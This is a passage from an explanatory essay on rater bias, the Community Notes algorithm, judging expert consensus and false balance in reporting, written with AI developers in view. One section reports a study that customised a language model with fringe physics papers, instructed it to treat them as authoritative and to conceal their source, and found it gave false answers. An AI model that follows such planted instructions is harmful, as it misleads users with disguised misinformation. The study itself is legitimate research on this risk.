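where "prior" is the person's earlier probability that bans reduce crime. For Gina this is 0.56 / 0.71, or 79%, and for Hugo it is 0.14 / 0.29, or 48%. If the study had reported the opposite, the two figures would change places. An observer would see each of them praise agreeable research and doubt the rest, although both are reasoning perfectly. Both also move towards the study's conclusion, Gina from 80% to 96% and Hugo from 20% to 59%.

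Trust in sources has a similar effect. If Gina's experience suggests that her party's experts are usually right, their endorsement is evidence for her. Hugo may have had the opposite experience. *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, a review of research on why Americans disagree about the climate, concludes that the findings are equally consistent with people rejecting unwelcome facts and with people wanting the truth but disagreeing about which evidence is credible.

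The objection is weaker for the handgun table, because participants had to say what the numbers showed, whatever they believed about real cities. Prior beliefs could still affect how carefully they checked, so Stagnaro and colleagues measured those beliefs. People were about 6 points more likely to be right when the answer matched their prior belief, but accounting for this only reduced the effect of political identity from 9.3 to 8.1 points. Some of the remaining effect could still reflect prior beliefs, because a single measure may not capture everything people think they know about a topic.

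Gina's 80% and Hugo's 20% could also come from earlier motivated reasoning, which no experiment on a single new study would detect. For a developer, though, how to correct a mistaken rating often matters more than where it came from. Hugo will respond to more good studies, but someone protecting an identity may not.

### Designs that can isolate a motive

One way to separate motivated reasoning from differences in knowledge is to give people a new identity at random. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) did this in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, which reports two experiments with 1,411 US adults. According to the Association for Psychological Science, a fake personality test randomly assigned participants to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They then judged statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece". Random assignment meant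 that the two teams knew the same amount about both countries on average, yet participants were more likely to accept statements that favoured their own team.

The analysis separately measured how well people could tell true statements from false ones and how willing they were to accept statements at all. Belonging to a team changed their willingness. This is strong evidence that partisan bias can arise without differences in knowledge. It doesn't show how much of the bias on real issues comes from motives, since Democrats and Republicans do know different things, and wrongly crediting Spain with a Nobel Prize has no consequences.

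Another design, used in the four studies of *Of preferences and priors* (4,010 participants in total), has some people judge the quality of a politically relevant study before learning its result and others judge it afterwards. Political sympathies with the result can't affect the blind ratings, so these serve as a benchmark. A difference between the later ratings and the benchmark isn't enough to show a motive, since Hugo had good reason to think less of the study once he knew its result. The researchers therefore also modelled what participants already believed and what they wanted to be true, and found that each biased the ratings independently.

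Researchers can also construct evidence that has a known correct interpretation. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes an experiment by Thaler in which participants first give an estimate that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. They then receive a possibly unreliable message saying either that the true figure is higher or that it is lower. Because they consider the two possibilities equally likely, neither message gives them reason to doubt its source. Participants still tended to trust the message that moved their beliefs in the direction they wanted. This design avoids the problem with Gina and Hugo, but few real messages have this form.

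Little and Nunnari's own test uses more realistic information and varies its order. A person who reasons correctly should reach the same conclusion from two pieces of information whichever comes first. But if learning their party's position creates a motive, it should have more effect when it comes before the arguments than after them. Participants read about real US ballot proposals. Endorsements from their own party affected their voting intentions more than twice as much as a favourable argument did, but the order made no difference. This suggests that participants treated the endorsement as information rather than as a reason to ignore the arguments.

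In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. Among people who knew their side before reading, the difference was almost 12%. The larger difference is hard to explain without a motive, since both groups read the same information. Little and Nunnari tentatively conclude that arguing matters more than party loyalty.

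That seems to conflict with the Spain and Greece experiments, where belonging to a team was enough on its own. But the tasks were different. People who judge a bare statement about Nobel Prizes have little evidence and may rely on their sympathies, while participants in the ballot experiments had arguments to consider. If this explanation is right, raters should receive the relevant evidence along with the claim. Developers who ask raters to defend an assigned answer should also let them read the evidence and record a judgment before they learn which answer they must defend.

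Feedback may also help. *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) found that partisans at first favoured information from their own side, but learned to trust credible sources from either party once they could see who had been right. Developers can give raters this kind of feedback on questions with known answers, but it is harder to give on disputed questions, where they most need unbiased raters.

### Community Notes

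Some systems reduce the influence of partisan raters without trying to work out anyone's motives. Community Notes, on the social network X, lets users write notes that correct or add context to a post, and lets other users rate whether each note is helpful. Martel (2024) cites research showing that people in such systems are more likely to flag posts from the other side and to rate fact-checks from their own side highly. A simple average of ratings would therefore favour whichever side had more raters. Community Notes instead looks for notes that are rated helpful by people who usually disagree.

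It does this with matrix factorisation, a method that explains a large table of ratings with a few numbers for each person and each item. In its basic form it works as follows:

1. Record each rating as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. Put the ratings in a table with a row for every rater and a column for every note. Most cells stay empty.
2. Predict each rating with the formula: rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n. Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is across viewpoints. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints.
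3. Adjust all these numbers until the predictions fit the ratings as closely as possible. A penalty for large values falls more heavily on i_n than on the factors, so the algorithm attributes a note's popularity to shared viewpoint where it can.
4. Show the note publicly if i_n is above a threshold, originally 0.40.

If some raters consistently like the notes that others dislike, the best-fitting factors will place the two groups at opposite ends of the scale, so the algorithm needs no data on anyone's party.

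Suppose two equally generous camps have factors of +1 and −1, the baseline is 0.2, and there is no penalty. A note attacks the second camp's favourite politician, and 90% of the first camp and 10% of the second rate it helpful. The formula fits these averages if i_n + f_n = 0.7 and i_n − f_n = −0.1, so i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.4, and the note stays hidden. If 80 of its 100 raters come from the first camp, 74% of all ratings are favourable, but i_n is still 0.3. Another note that 70% of each camp finds helpful has i_n = 0.5 and appears, even though a smaller share of its ratings are favourable.

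When rival camps both call a note helpful, their agreement is useful evidence because at least one of them probably isn't doing so for partisan reasons. But the formula doesn't account for whether the note is true. The note with the 90% and 10% ratings would stay hidden even if it were an accurate correction that one camp refused to accept. A false note would pass if both camps believed it. A note saying that antibiotics work for colds might pass this way, since belief in them doesn't seem to depend on party.

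When Community Notes rejects an accurate note, readers see the post without it. Using i_n as a reward would be worse, because the model would learn to avoid true statements that one camp disliked. It is safer to treat a high i_n as support for an answer and a low one as a reason to check the evidence.

The method is also difficult to apply to preference data. The algorithm finds whatever division among raters best explains their ratings, and that division need not be political. Raters often disagree about length, for example, so the main factor might separate people who like long answers from people who like short ones. The algorithm also needs raters who have rated many of the same items, and most preference datasets have only a few ratings per item.

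### What a motive says about the claim

A rater's bias changes how much one can learn from their rating, but even clear proof of bias doesn't show that the rating is wrong. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being false, and a rater with no stake in it labels claims correctly 80% of the time. If this rater labels the claim false, the probability that it is false rises to 80%. A second rater wants the claim to be false, and would label it false 95% of the time if it is false and 70% of the time if it is true. If this rater labels it false, the probability rises only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70), or about 58%.

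The biased rater's "false" is still weak evidence that the claim is false. It would be evidence that the claim is true only if the rater rejected true claims more often than false ones. The same rater's "true" is strong evidence, because they would give that label to 30% of true claims and only 5% of false ones. It makes the claim about 86% likely to be true. Dropping every biased rater would discard these informative ratings. The error matrix in Dawid and Skene's method can represent a rater whose "true" is more reliable than their "false", provided there is enough other evidence about which claims are true.

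A developer usually needs to see many of a rater's answers to tell whether the rater is biased. Mistakes that nearly all favour one side suggest a motive more strongly than a single mistake does. This test also mattered in the libel trial of the Holocaust denier David Irving. But an honest person with one mistaken belief could also make many errors in the same direction. The developer also needs to know independently which answers are mistakes. If the answer key leans towards one party, honest raters from the other will appear biased.

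Raters can also accuse the developer of motivated reasoning. Little and Nunnari observe that both sides in political arguments often feel equally sure that they are rational and their opponents biased. The meta-analysis *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) found nearly equal bias in liberals and conservatives, with correlations of 0.235 and 0.255. These averages don't show how much of the bias comes from motives and how much from prior beliefs, but they give neither side grounds to exempt itself. A motive alone can't refute a claim. If it could, both sides would be wrong when they disagreed about whether unemployment had risen, even though one of them must be right.

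A developer's staff have political views too, and may have a commercial interest in which answer prevails. Before overriding raters on a charged question, the developer can have reviewers judge the quality of the evidence without seeing which answer it supports.

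## When does expert agreement settle a question?

Reviewers can judge evidence fairly only if they understand it, and on technical questions most people don't. So a developer's staff will usually have to rely on experts, and will need to know whom to trust when experts disagree and how much weight to give their agreement.

### Choosing between rival experts

Suppose a developer asks two toxicologists whether the pesticide used near the school is harmless below a certain dose. Ines says it is and Jonas says it isn't. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could reasonably trust one of them over the other. By an expert, he means someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it, whatever their reputation. He considers five kinds of evidence:

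1. the arguments that each expert gives
2. the number of other experts who agree with each
3. other experts' opinions of their competence, including degrees and other credentials
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

A novice usually can't check what Ines says about how cells repair DNA, or whether it supports her conclusion. But the novice can notice that Jonas answers all her objections while she leaves his unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence that Jonas knows more. Quick, smooth replies are weaker evidence because coaching can produce them.

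Experts' interests are often easier to check. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. That gap is a reason for caution about company-sponsored research, though some of it could arise if companies mainly pay for studies of their more promising drugs.

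Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Most people can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there at the time can see whether the astronomers were right. A car owner can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked. Experts with proven records can then vouch for their students and colleagues. Toxicologists who study low doses rarely get such a clear test, since nobody would notice two extra cancers in a million people. Goldman calls his overall conclusion "decidedly mixed".

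Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic. She argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge whether scientists are competent, honest and responsive to criticism. She ranks competence from laypeople, through science graduates and scientists in other fields, to active researchers in the field and then its leaders. Signs of dishonesty include using misleading statistics and taking payment from people with a stake in the result. Signs of irresponsibility include refusing to share data and repeating a claim without answering those who have refuted it. In her example, someone who denies evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading to modern whales, but the denier simply repeats the claim, and even a listener who knows nothing about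 whales can see that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist.

Anderson's ladder gives a developer a reason to check what "expert rater" means. The experts in MultiPref qualified partly by having a university degree. On a technical question outside their subject, that degree would place them only a little above laypeople.

People with false beliefs need Anderson's criteria most and may be the most likely to misapply them. Someone who believes a medical myth may think that its promoters are honest outsiders and that every doctor has a conflict of interest. *Second-order assessment of scientific expert claims and sharing epistemic burdens* uses a suspended Ebola vaccine trial in Ghana to show how hard it can be for laypeople to assess experts, and argues that experts should do more to help them. A developer can spend more time on these checks than most citizens can, but its staff may start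 out believing the same myths.

### When another expert adds nothing

If most toxicologists side with Jonas, the weight of their agreement depends on how they formed their views. Let H be his claim that the pesticide has no harmless dose. Learning that Jonas believes H multiplies the odds in its favour by

P(Jonas believes H, if H is true) / P(Jonas believes H, if H is false)

Learning that his colleague Karin agrees multiplies the odds again, by

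P(Karin agrees with Jonas, if H is true) / P(Karin agrees with Jonas, if H is false)

Suppose the probability of H starts at 50%, and Jonas believes 80% of true claims of this kind and 20% of false ones. His support raises it to 80%. If Karin believes whatever Jonas believes, the second ratio is 1, so her agreement adds nothing. Goldman compares this to a guru with slavish followers. He also shows that her agreement adds nothing even if she follows Jonas only some of the time, as long as she does so equally often when he is right and when he is wrong.

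Now suppose Karin checks Jonas's reasoning and accepts 90% of his true conclusions but only 45% of his false ones. The ratio of these rates is 2, so the probability of H rises to 89%. Karin can add evidence without her own laboratory, but only if she catches some of his mistakes. A developer who consults five specialists should therefore ask how each reached the answer. If all five relied on the same review article, the developer has learned little beyond that article's conclusion.

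### What explains a consensus

Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that agreement is evidence of truth when shared knowledge best explains it. Often something else explains it better. Soviet scientists, for example, risked being sent to the Gulag if they rejected Trofim Lysenko's theory of biological adaptation. In 1956, leading American geneticists signed a report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements among them about safe levels. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty.

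Miller gives three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation:

1. The experts share basic standards of evidence and technical language, so that they are agreeing about the same thing.
2. Several different kinds of evidence appear to support the conclusion, and the experts aren't ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
3. The experts are socially diverse, for instance in their nationality, gender and sources of funding.

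Miller argues that the third condition is needed even when the evidence looks varied. Miller's example is an imaginary consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Population studies find no link, and chemical studies suggest that smoke becomes less harmful in open air. But tobacco companies turn out to have helped pay for all the research, so their money explains the agreement better than knowledge does.

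A group can meet each condition to varying degrees. If it fails them, its conclusion may still be true, but the agreement is no extra reason to believe it. A consensus does not have to be unanimous. If 100 experts each have a 95% chance of accepting a claim, independently of one another, the chance that all of them accept it is only 0.6%, but the chance that more than 90 do is 97%.

Experts may also agree on less than they seem to. Physicists who interpret quantum mechanics differently use the same mathematics and expect the same experimental results, but they disagree about what the theory implies about reality. Miller would say they share knowledge only of the part they all accept. A developer could justifiably correct a rater who gets an experimental result wrong, but not one who prefers an unpopular interpretation.

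Anderson recommends checking for a consensus in reviews of the research literature, surveys of experts, and reports by leading scientists. On climate change, she cites the historian Naomi Oreskes's 2004 survey of research papers, which found that 75% endorsed the view that humans are causing warming or took it for granted, 25% took no position, and none rejected it. A government agency's official position is a less direct guide, since agencies sometimes depart from the research. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment where no consensus has formed.

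### A threshold of 95%

In *What is future-proof science?*, Vickers (2022) proposes that a claim will last as long as science does if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of its members would call the claim a scientific fact. He maintains that no claim meeting these criteria has ever been overturned. For example, he regards it as established that smoking causes cancer, even though many details of how it does so remain open.

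Vickers also set up a project to measure scientists' agreement. The wording of the question mattered a great deal. According to Coda Story, an early trial question led scientists to argue about whether the colour of grass is an objective property, and the data were nearly worthless.

In *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues next tested a plainer statement, that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes Covid-19. In June 2023, they emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries. Of the 6,807 who replied, only 93.2% agreed with the statement.

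That is below Vickers's threshold, although the claim is as secure as almost anything in medicine. (Where the virus came from is a separate and much more open question.) Physicists agreed at almost the same rate, 93.5%, so including scientists from unrelated fields doesn't explain the result. Vickers and colleagues suggest other reasons. Some scientists think that nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt. One participant said that a virus triggers Covid but that lifestyle and other illnesses also help cause it. The form also listed "strongly disagree" first, which may have led a few people to choose it.

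The true level of agreement among everyone contacted may be even lower. Halfway through the survey, 95.2% of 4,505 respondents had agreed, so only about 89% of later respondents did. If the scientists who never answered resembled the late respondents, overall agreement would be about 91%. In a 2024 survey of astrobiologists, agreement fell similarly, from 89.7% after two days to 86.5% at the end.

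So a developer shouldn't treat a claim as open just because it scores 93% in a survey like this. Comparing the claim with others tested in the same way would be more useful. If scientists agreed that a vaccine doesn't cause a certain disease as strongly as they agree that a virus causes Covid, calling the vaccine question open would be hard to defend. Vickers and colleagues chose the Covid statement partly to provide such a baseline. More comparisons may follow, since over 80 institutions have provisionally agreed to take part in the 2024–27 phase of the project, now called C-SCOPE.

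Even a perfect survey would measure only how many scientists agree. Hawks's *Consilience, convergence, and consensus* discusses an editorial by Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, who thinks the public mistakes scientific consensus for the result of an opinion poll. Thorp uses the term to mean a process in which different lines of evidence come to support the same conclusion. If a consensus rests on a headcount, opponents can easily attack it by finding a few scientists who disagree. Miller's conditions help with this problem because they direct attention to the reasons for the agreement.

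### Consensuses that were wrong

From the mid-1950s, most scientists believed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. According to Miller, that consensus lasted about thirty years, even though some researchers argued that bacteria were responsible. In 1984, Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria, then cured himself with antibiotics. He and Robin Warren won the 2005 Nobel Prize for their work.

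The mistake persisted for several independent reasons. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory in 1954, and the theory's supporters had much lower standing. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach. Drug companies earned more from patients who took antacids for years than they would from a single course of antibiotics. These factors could mislead people with different interests, so diversity alone wouldn't have protected them. Miller's second condition handles this case better, because contrary evidence was available and most experts dismissed it.

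The ulcer case would refute Vickers's historical claim if at least 95% of a large and diverse community had called the acid theory a fact, but nobody seems to have measured this at the time. The lack of such measurements is a general weakness in the claim, because its defenders can say of almost any failed consensus that support must have been below 95%. Surveys taken now will allow a fairer test, though it may take decades to see which of the surveyed scientific claims survive.

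The history of continental drift gives some support to the requirement that a community be international. Vickers and colleagues note that from the 1930s to the 1950s, scientists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss the idea as hopeless, while those in South Africa were more open to it. A poll of American geologists might have made the question look settled when geologists worldwide still disagreed.

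Newton's laws of motion may be a harder case for Vickers. Nineteenth-century physicists in many countries relied on them, and probably almost all would have called them facts. The laws turned out to be false as exact laws for objects at any speed, but they are still excellent for calculating the forces on a bridge. That narrower claim survived because it went little beyond what people had tested, so a developer who overrides raters because experts agree should word the correct answer just as narrowly.

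### Who counts as an expert

The result of an expert survey also depends on whom it includes. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it "epistemic trespassing" when experts pass judgment in fields where they lack competence. Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, later promoted high doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment, but controlled trials at the Mayo Clinic did not support this. His prize was good evidence that he understood chemical bonds, but much weaker evidence that he understood cancer treatment.

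Some questions, which Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, belong to several fields. For example, the question of whether an asteroid killed the dinosaurs involves fossils, rock chemistry and the physics of impacts. The physicist Luis Alvarez was outside his own field when he proposed in 1980 that an asteroid was responsible, but he worked with a geologist and two chemists. On such questions, a developer should ask specialists from each field about their own part, then ask at least one person who understands how the parts fit together.

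People without credentials can know things that specialists have missed. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria in northern England. The government banned the sale of affected sheep and at first expected the ban to last three weeks. Its scientists had assumed the caesium would behave as it does in clay soils, but plants could still absorb it from the hills' acid, peaty soil. Some restrictions lasted until 2012.

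The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed the farmers, found that they had noticed other mistakes. Scientists had put sheep in pens to test whether spreading a mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that sheep accustomed to open hills would lose condition in pens, and the scientists eventually gave up the experiment. The farmers weren't experts on caesium, but they knew far more than the scientists about how sheep live on those hills, and the experiment depended on both kinds of knowledge.

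Steven Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996) describes a similar case among American AIDS activists in the 1980s and 1990s. They taught themselves virology and clinical trial methods. They also knew from experience that some patients, fearing they would get a placebo, shared their pills or secretly took other drugs, which made the results less reliable. Researchers came to accept some of their criticisms, and activists gained seats on committees that planned trials.

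Anderson's ladder would place the farmers on its lowest rung, though she says that laypeople often have local knowledge that matters to scientific questions. Conversely, a few trained scientists have denied that HIV causes AIDS, and their qualifications don't make up for their weak evidence. A developer should therefore ask what a person is in a position to know about the particular claim, and treat credentials as only part of the answer.

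Credentials and a professional style don't reliably distinguish fringe science from mainstream science. Many people who write fringe papers are qualified scientists who know how a paper should look. *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy* (Harry Collins, Andrew Bartlett and Luis Reyes-Galindo, 2017) distinguishes fringe from mainstream physics by how people practise it, without first deciding who is right. Mainstream physicists value originality, but they also build on shared results and try to persuade their colleagues. Fringe physicists put much more weight on individual originality, and their meetings can include many theories that contradict one another.

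These marks help a policymaker who has no time to check every theory, but they don't prove that a theory is false. A lone scientist with a good idea might show some of them. Marshall's colleagues could have called him eccentric for drinking bacteria, but other doctors could test his claim on their own patients.

### The case for keeping dissent

Suppose a developer could have trained a medical chatbot in 1975 using answers about ulcers that specialists had labeled. Nearly all the specialists would have marked the theory that bacteria cause ulcers as false. If the developer had kept only the majority label, the chatbot would have repeated the mistake to every patient who asked, and staff could not have checked later whether any specialists had disagreed or why.

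Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, use the term "perspectival homogenization" for the unjustified exclusion or weakening of relevant disagreement during AI development. They point out that a majority vote can remove the labels of the people who know most. In content moderation, for example, models have wrongly marked posts in African American English as toxic and failed to recognise homophobic posts as hate speech.

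Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement matters on complex factual questions as well as in subjective or political tasks. Dissenters can contribute evidence that others lack and force the majority to defend assumptions it hadn't noticed. They also want developers to address disagreement at every stage, because the team that labels the data often has no control over the finished model, and a later team can't restore disagreements that the first one deleted. Recruiting people from different groups isn't enough, because belonging to a group doesn't guarantee the insight that its members' experience can provide.

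This is a strong argument for recording dissent, but it doesn't follow that a model should express it in every answer. Fazelpour and Fleisher limit their case to relevant disagreement, and deciding what is relevant also requires judging experts. A developer can train the model on the best-supported answer and still store the minority labels and the reasons for them. The reasons matter most because a later reviewer can check a claim such as "Bacteria from these patients' stomachs grew in our laboratory", whereas a bare vote against the acid theory gives the reviewer nothing to check.

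### Language models and fringe physics

If language models could judge expertise themselves, developers might need human experts less. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, doubt that models can. They argue that scientists learn which work to ignore through years of personal contact with colleagues, which models have never had. In their view, models usually give mainstream answers on technical subjects because mainstream science dominates online writing about those subjects.

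Their main experiment used GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models. The two physicists on the team chose ten papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine-structure constant, a number of about 1/137 that describes the strength of the electromagnetic force. The papers came from viXra, an online archive for alternative views. For each topic, the researchers gave the ten papers to a customised version of the model. They instructed it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to give references that would lead back to viXra.

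The ordinary model and the customised versions then answered five questions on the constant and six on gravitational waves. Asked whether the constant can be derived from the best way of packing objects together, the ordinary model answered that such attempts had no theoretical basis, while the customised version answered yes. Two experts marked the answers out of ten for correctness, giving the ordinary model 6 to 10 and the customised versions about 0 to 2. They differed most, with marks of 6 and 10, over the ordinary model's answer on whether a deeper law might explain the constant, which physicists don't yet know.

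The experiment doesn't show whether a model can tell fringe science from mainstream science, because the researchers told the customised versions which papers to trust. A version that followed its instructions perfectly would have given the same bad answers. A better test would mix fringe and mainstream papers without labels and ask the model to assess them.

An informal test by the same team comes closer to this. They asked several models to write up an invented discovery in which the LIGO observatory had detected a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling into a black hole of 1,000. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star can't be more massive than about 2.5 suns, and none noticed that LIGO couldn't have detected such a system. A specialist would catch both errors, though the team hadn't asked the models to look for mistakes.

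In the main experiment, the researchers took about ten hours to choose the papers for each topic and didn't need to retrain the model. Collins and colleagues point out that anyone who can adjust a model to remove harmful material can also adjust it to add some. Similarly, a developer with the power to correct raters could use it to introduce errors, so outsiders need to be able to see which experts the developer relied on and why.

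### What experts can't settle

Even a consensus that meets all of Miller's conditions leaves questions of value open. Hydrologists could correct Ben's estimate of the flood risk, but they would have no special authority to tell Chloe what her sea view is worth. Anderson says that scientists have no special expertise on the value judgments in their work, and that in a democracy ordinary people are entitled to criticise those judgments. When a panel of scientists recommends a policy, a developer should therefore separate the panel's findings from its recommendation.

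Some people may be experts on values. In *Moral Experts* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that moral philosophers should be more likely than others to reach a sound moral conclusion, because they are trained in argument, understand moral concepts, and have time to think.

Other philosophers doubt it, partly because people with the same training still disagree about the most basic moral questions. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, roughly a third of respondents favoured each of the three main theories of ethics. Training may not remove ordinary biases either. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgments at least as much as it affected other people's.

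These findings make it hard for a developer to identify moral experts, though they don't prove that moral expertise is impossible. Goldman's best test is the track record, which requires cases where everyone can eventually see who was right. A panel of ethicists can show that two of a developer's rules conflict, and the developer can check the reasoning. But if the panel concludes that doctors should take the dying woman off the ventilator, no later event will show whether it was right.

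## What harm comes from false balance, and what from false certainty?

Even when a developer knows what experts think and how confident they are, a model can misreport it in two ways. False balance means presenting positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one, and false certainty means presenting a question as settled when the evidence leaves it open. Most research on false balance comes from journalism, where reporters followed a norm of giving both sides long before chat models existed.

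### Counting balance in the news

In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) studied how four leading US newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. According to ScienceBlog, they randomly sampled 636 of 3,543 articles. Among those that discussed the causes of warming, about 53% gave roughly equal attention to human activity and natural variation. Another 35% presented both but stressed the human contribution. The rest were split almost evenly between articles that mentioned only the human contribution and articles that stressed doubts about it.

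Whether an article is falsely balanced depends partly on when it was published. In 1990, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, wrote that the warming so far could be largely natural. By 2001, it considered most of the warming of the previous 50 years likely to be due to greenhouse gases. An article that gave natural causes and greenhouse gases equal space could have been fair in 1990 and misleading in 2002. Researchers would also need an experiment, rather than a count of balanced articles, to show whether readers came away with false beliefs.

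### What balanced reports do to readers

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read different news articles. One article gave claims for and against a discredited link between vaccines and autism. The others gave only one side or covered something unrelated. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. The analysis suggests that they were less certain because they thought experts disagreed. In a companion experiment with 320 undergraduates, *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), readers of a balanced article were also less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children.

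Effects of this kind are modest. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) designed the first experiment in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* to detect an effect of 0.34 standard deviations, a size they chose based on earlier research. With a difference that large between two groups, a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there is no difference.

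Dixon and Clarke's readers may have known nothing else about what experts thought. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave people exact figures. In three experiments, participants saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated the film's overall score out of 100. Some also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews, labelled as such. Those participants distinguished less sharply between films that critics agreed were good and films that had divided them, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The largest difference came from the experiment in which participants had to rate each excerpt, and so had to read it. Even there, the excerpts lowered the average estimate for the good films only from 89 to 84.

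In another experiment, 393 people each saw how a panel of economists had divided on a statement, and some also read a comment from an economist on each side.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two random panellists share a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
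| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

Participants had to estimate the chance in the last column, which is the sum of the squares of the other three. For the carbon tax, it is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87%. Reading the two comments made people see much less agreement on the first two statements but hardly affected the others. It also made them less likely to think that the economists agreed enough on those two statements to guide government policy. Showing the figures after the comments instead of before made no detectable difference to how much agreement people saw.

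### How a reasonable reader can go wrong

Terzian (2025), in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, describes how a balanced report can lead readers to a false belief. Readers learn that people disagree about a claim, infer that there are good reasons on both sides, and suspend judgment. This can be sensible. In Terzian's example, a woman takes an unsigned painting to a university's only two painting experts. One says it is by a famous artist and the other says it isn't. She has no reason to trust one more than the other, so she should stay undecided.

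A reader of a balanced article seems to be in the same position, but a reporter chose the two experts because they disagreed. For someone who can't assess the science, the article may be the only indication of how the evidence divides. Terzian argues that such readers can reason well and still reach a false conclusion. Audiences also tend to assume that a report gives each view the attention it deserves. News organisations can predict this, so she thinks they are to blame for the result even if every quotation is accurate.

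Reporters sometimes know which side is right and still present both equally. Terzian cites research on the BBC's coverage of the 2019 British election, when the Conservative Party claimed to be building 40 new hospitals. The BBC's fact-checkers concluded that the claim was false, but its main television news programme simply followed the prime minister's claim with the opposition leader's rebuttal. The researchers suspected that editors feared looking biased, and AI companies have similar reasons to fear it.

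Terzian's argument fits Dixon and Clarke's readers better than it fits Koehler's. Someone who has just read that 93% of economists agree has no good reason to be impressed by one of the 2% who disagree. Koehler suggests that people may not allow for how the comments were selected, may drift towards the middle of two opposing views, or may feel less sure of anything when they notice a conflict. If so, a chat model can mislead people by quoting a critic at length, even when it also reports how few experts share the critic's view.

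### Which remedies worked

The most common remedy is a weight-of-evidence statement, which tells readers how much support each side has. Imundo and Rapp (2021) tested such statements in three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian's claims lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, even when the consensus view was presented alongside them and whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. Estimates did not drop among people who then read a statement about the broad agreement among experts, and some of their estimates and beliefs rose above the starting level. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) quotes the two researchers' view that such statements let journalists include fringe voices without making a consensus look controversial.

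This seems to conflict with Koehler's results, because the comments misled his participants even though they saw precise figures. But readers have to work out the majority view from a table, which is harder than reading a sentence that states what most experts think. Koehler also cites an experiment in which figures about vaccines and autism worked better alongside a photograph of scientists who held the majority view.

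Schmid and colleagues compared other remedies in three experiments with 887 people, nearly all of them students. Participants read about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine, then watched a mock television debate in which someone attacked the vaccine. The debate made them less willing to get vaccinated. Inviting five defenders of the vaccine and one opponent, instead of three of each, did not reliably help, even when all the guests spoke. Warning participants about false balance before the debate helped, as did having a defender answer the opponent's claims.

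The defender's replies helped more than the warning. In the second experiment, having a defender reply accounted for 7.8% of the otherwise unexplained variation in how much people's intentions changed, and the warning for 3.7%. In the third, the figures were 12.9% and 1.8%. A chat model should therefore explain why a false claim is wrong and also say that experts reject it.

Stating the expert consensus or replying to misinformation may not work. Kause and Schmid (2025), in *Expert Consensus Messaging as a Lever Against Vaccination Misinformation*, told half of 1,020 Germans that 90% of physicians would recommend an invented vaccine. Everyone then read misinformation about the vaccine, and some also read replies to it. Neither the message nor the replies significantly changed how convincing people found the misinformation or whether they intended to get vaccinated.

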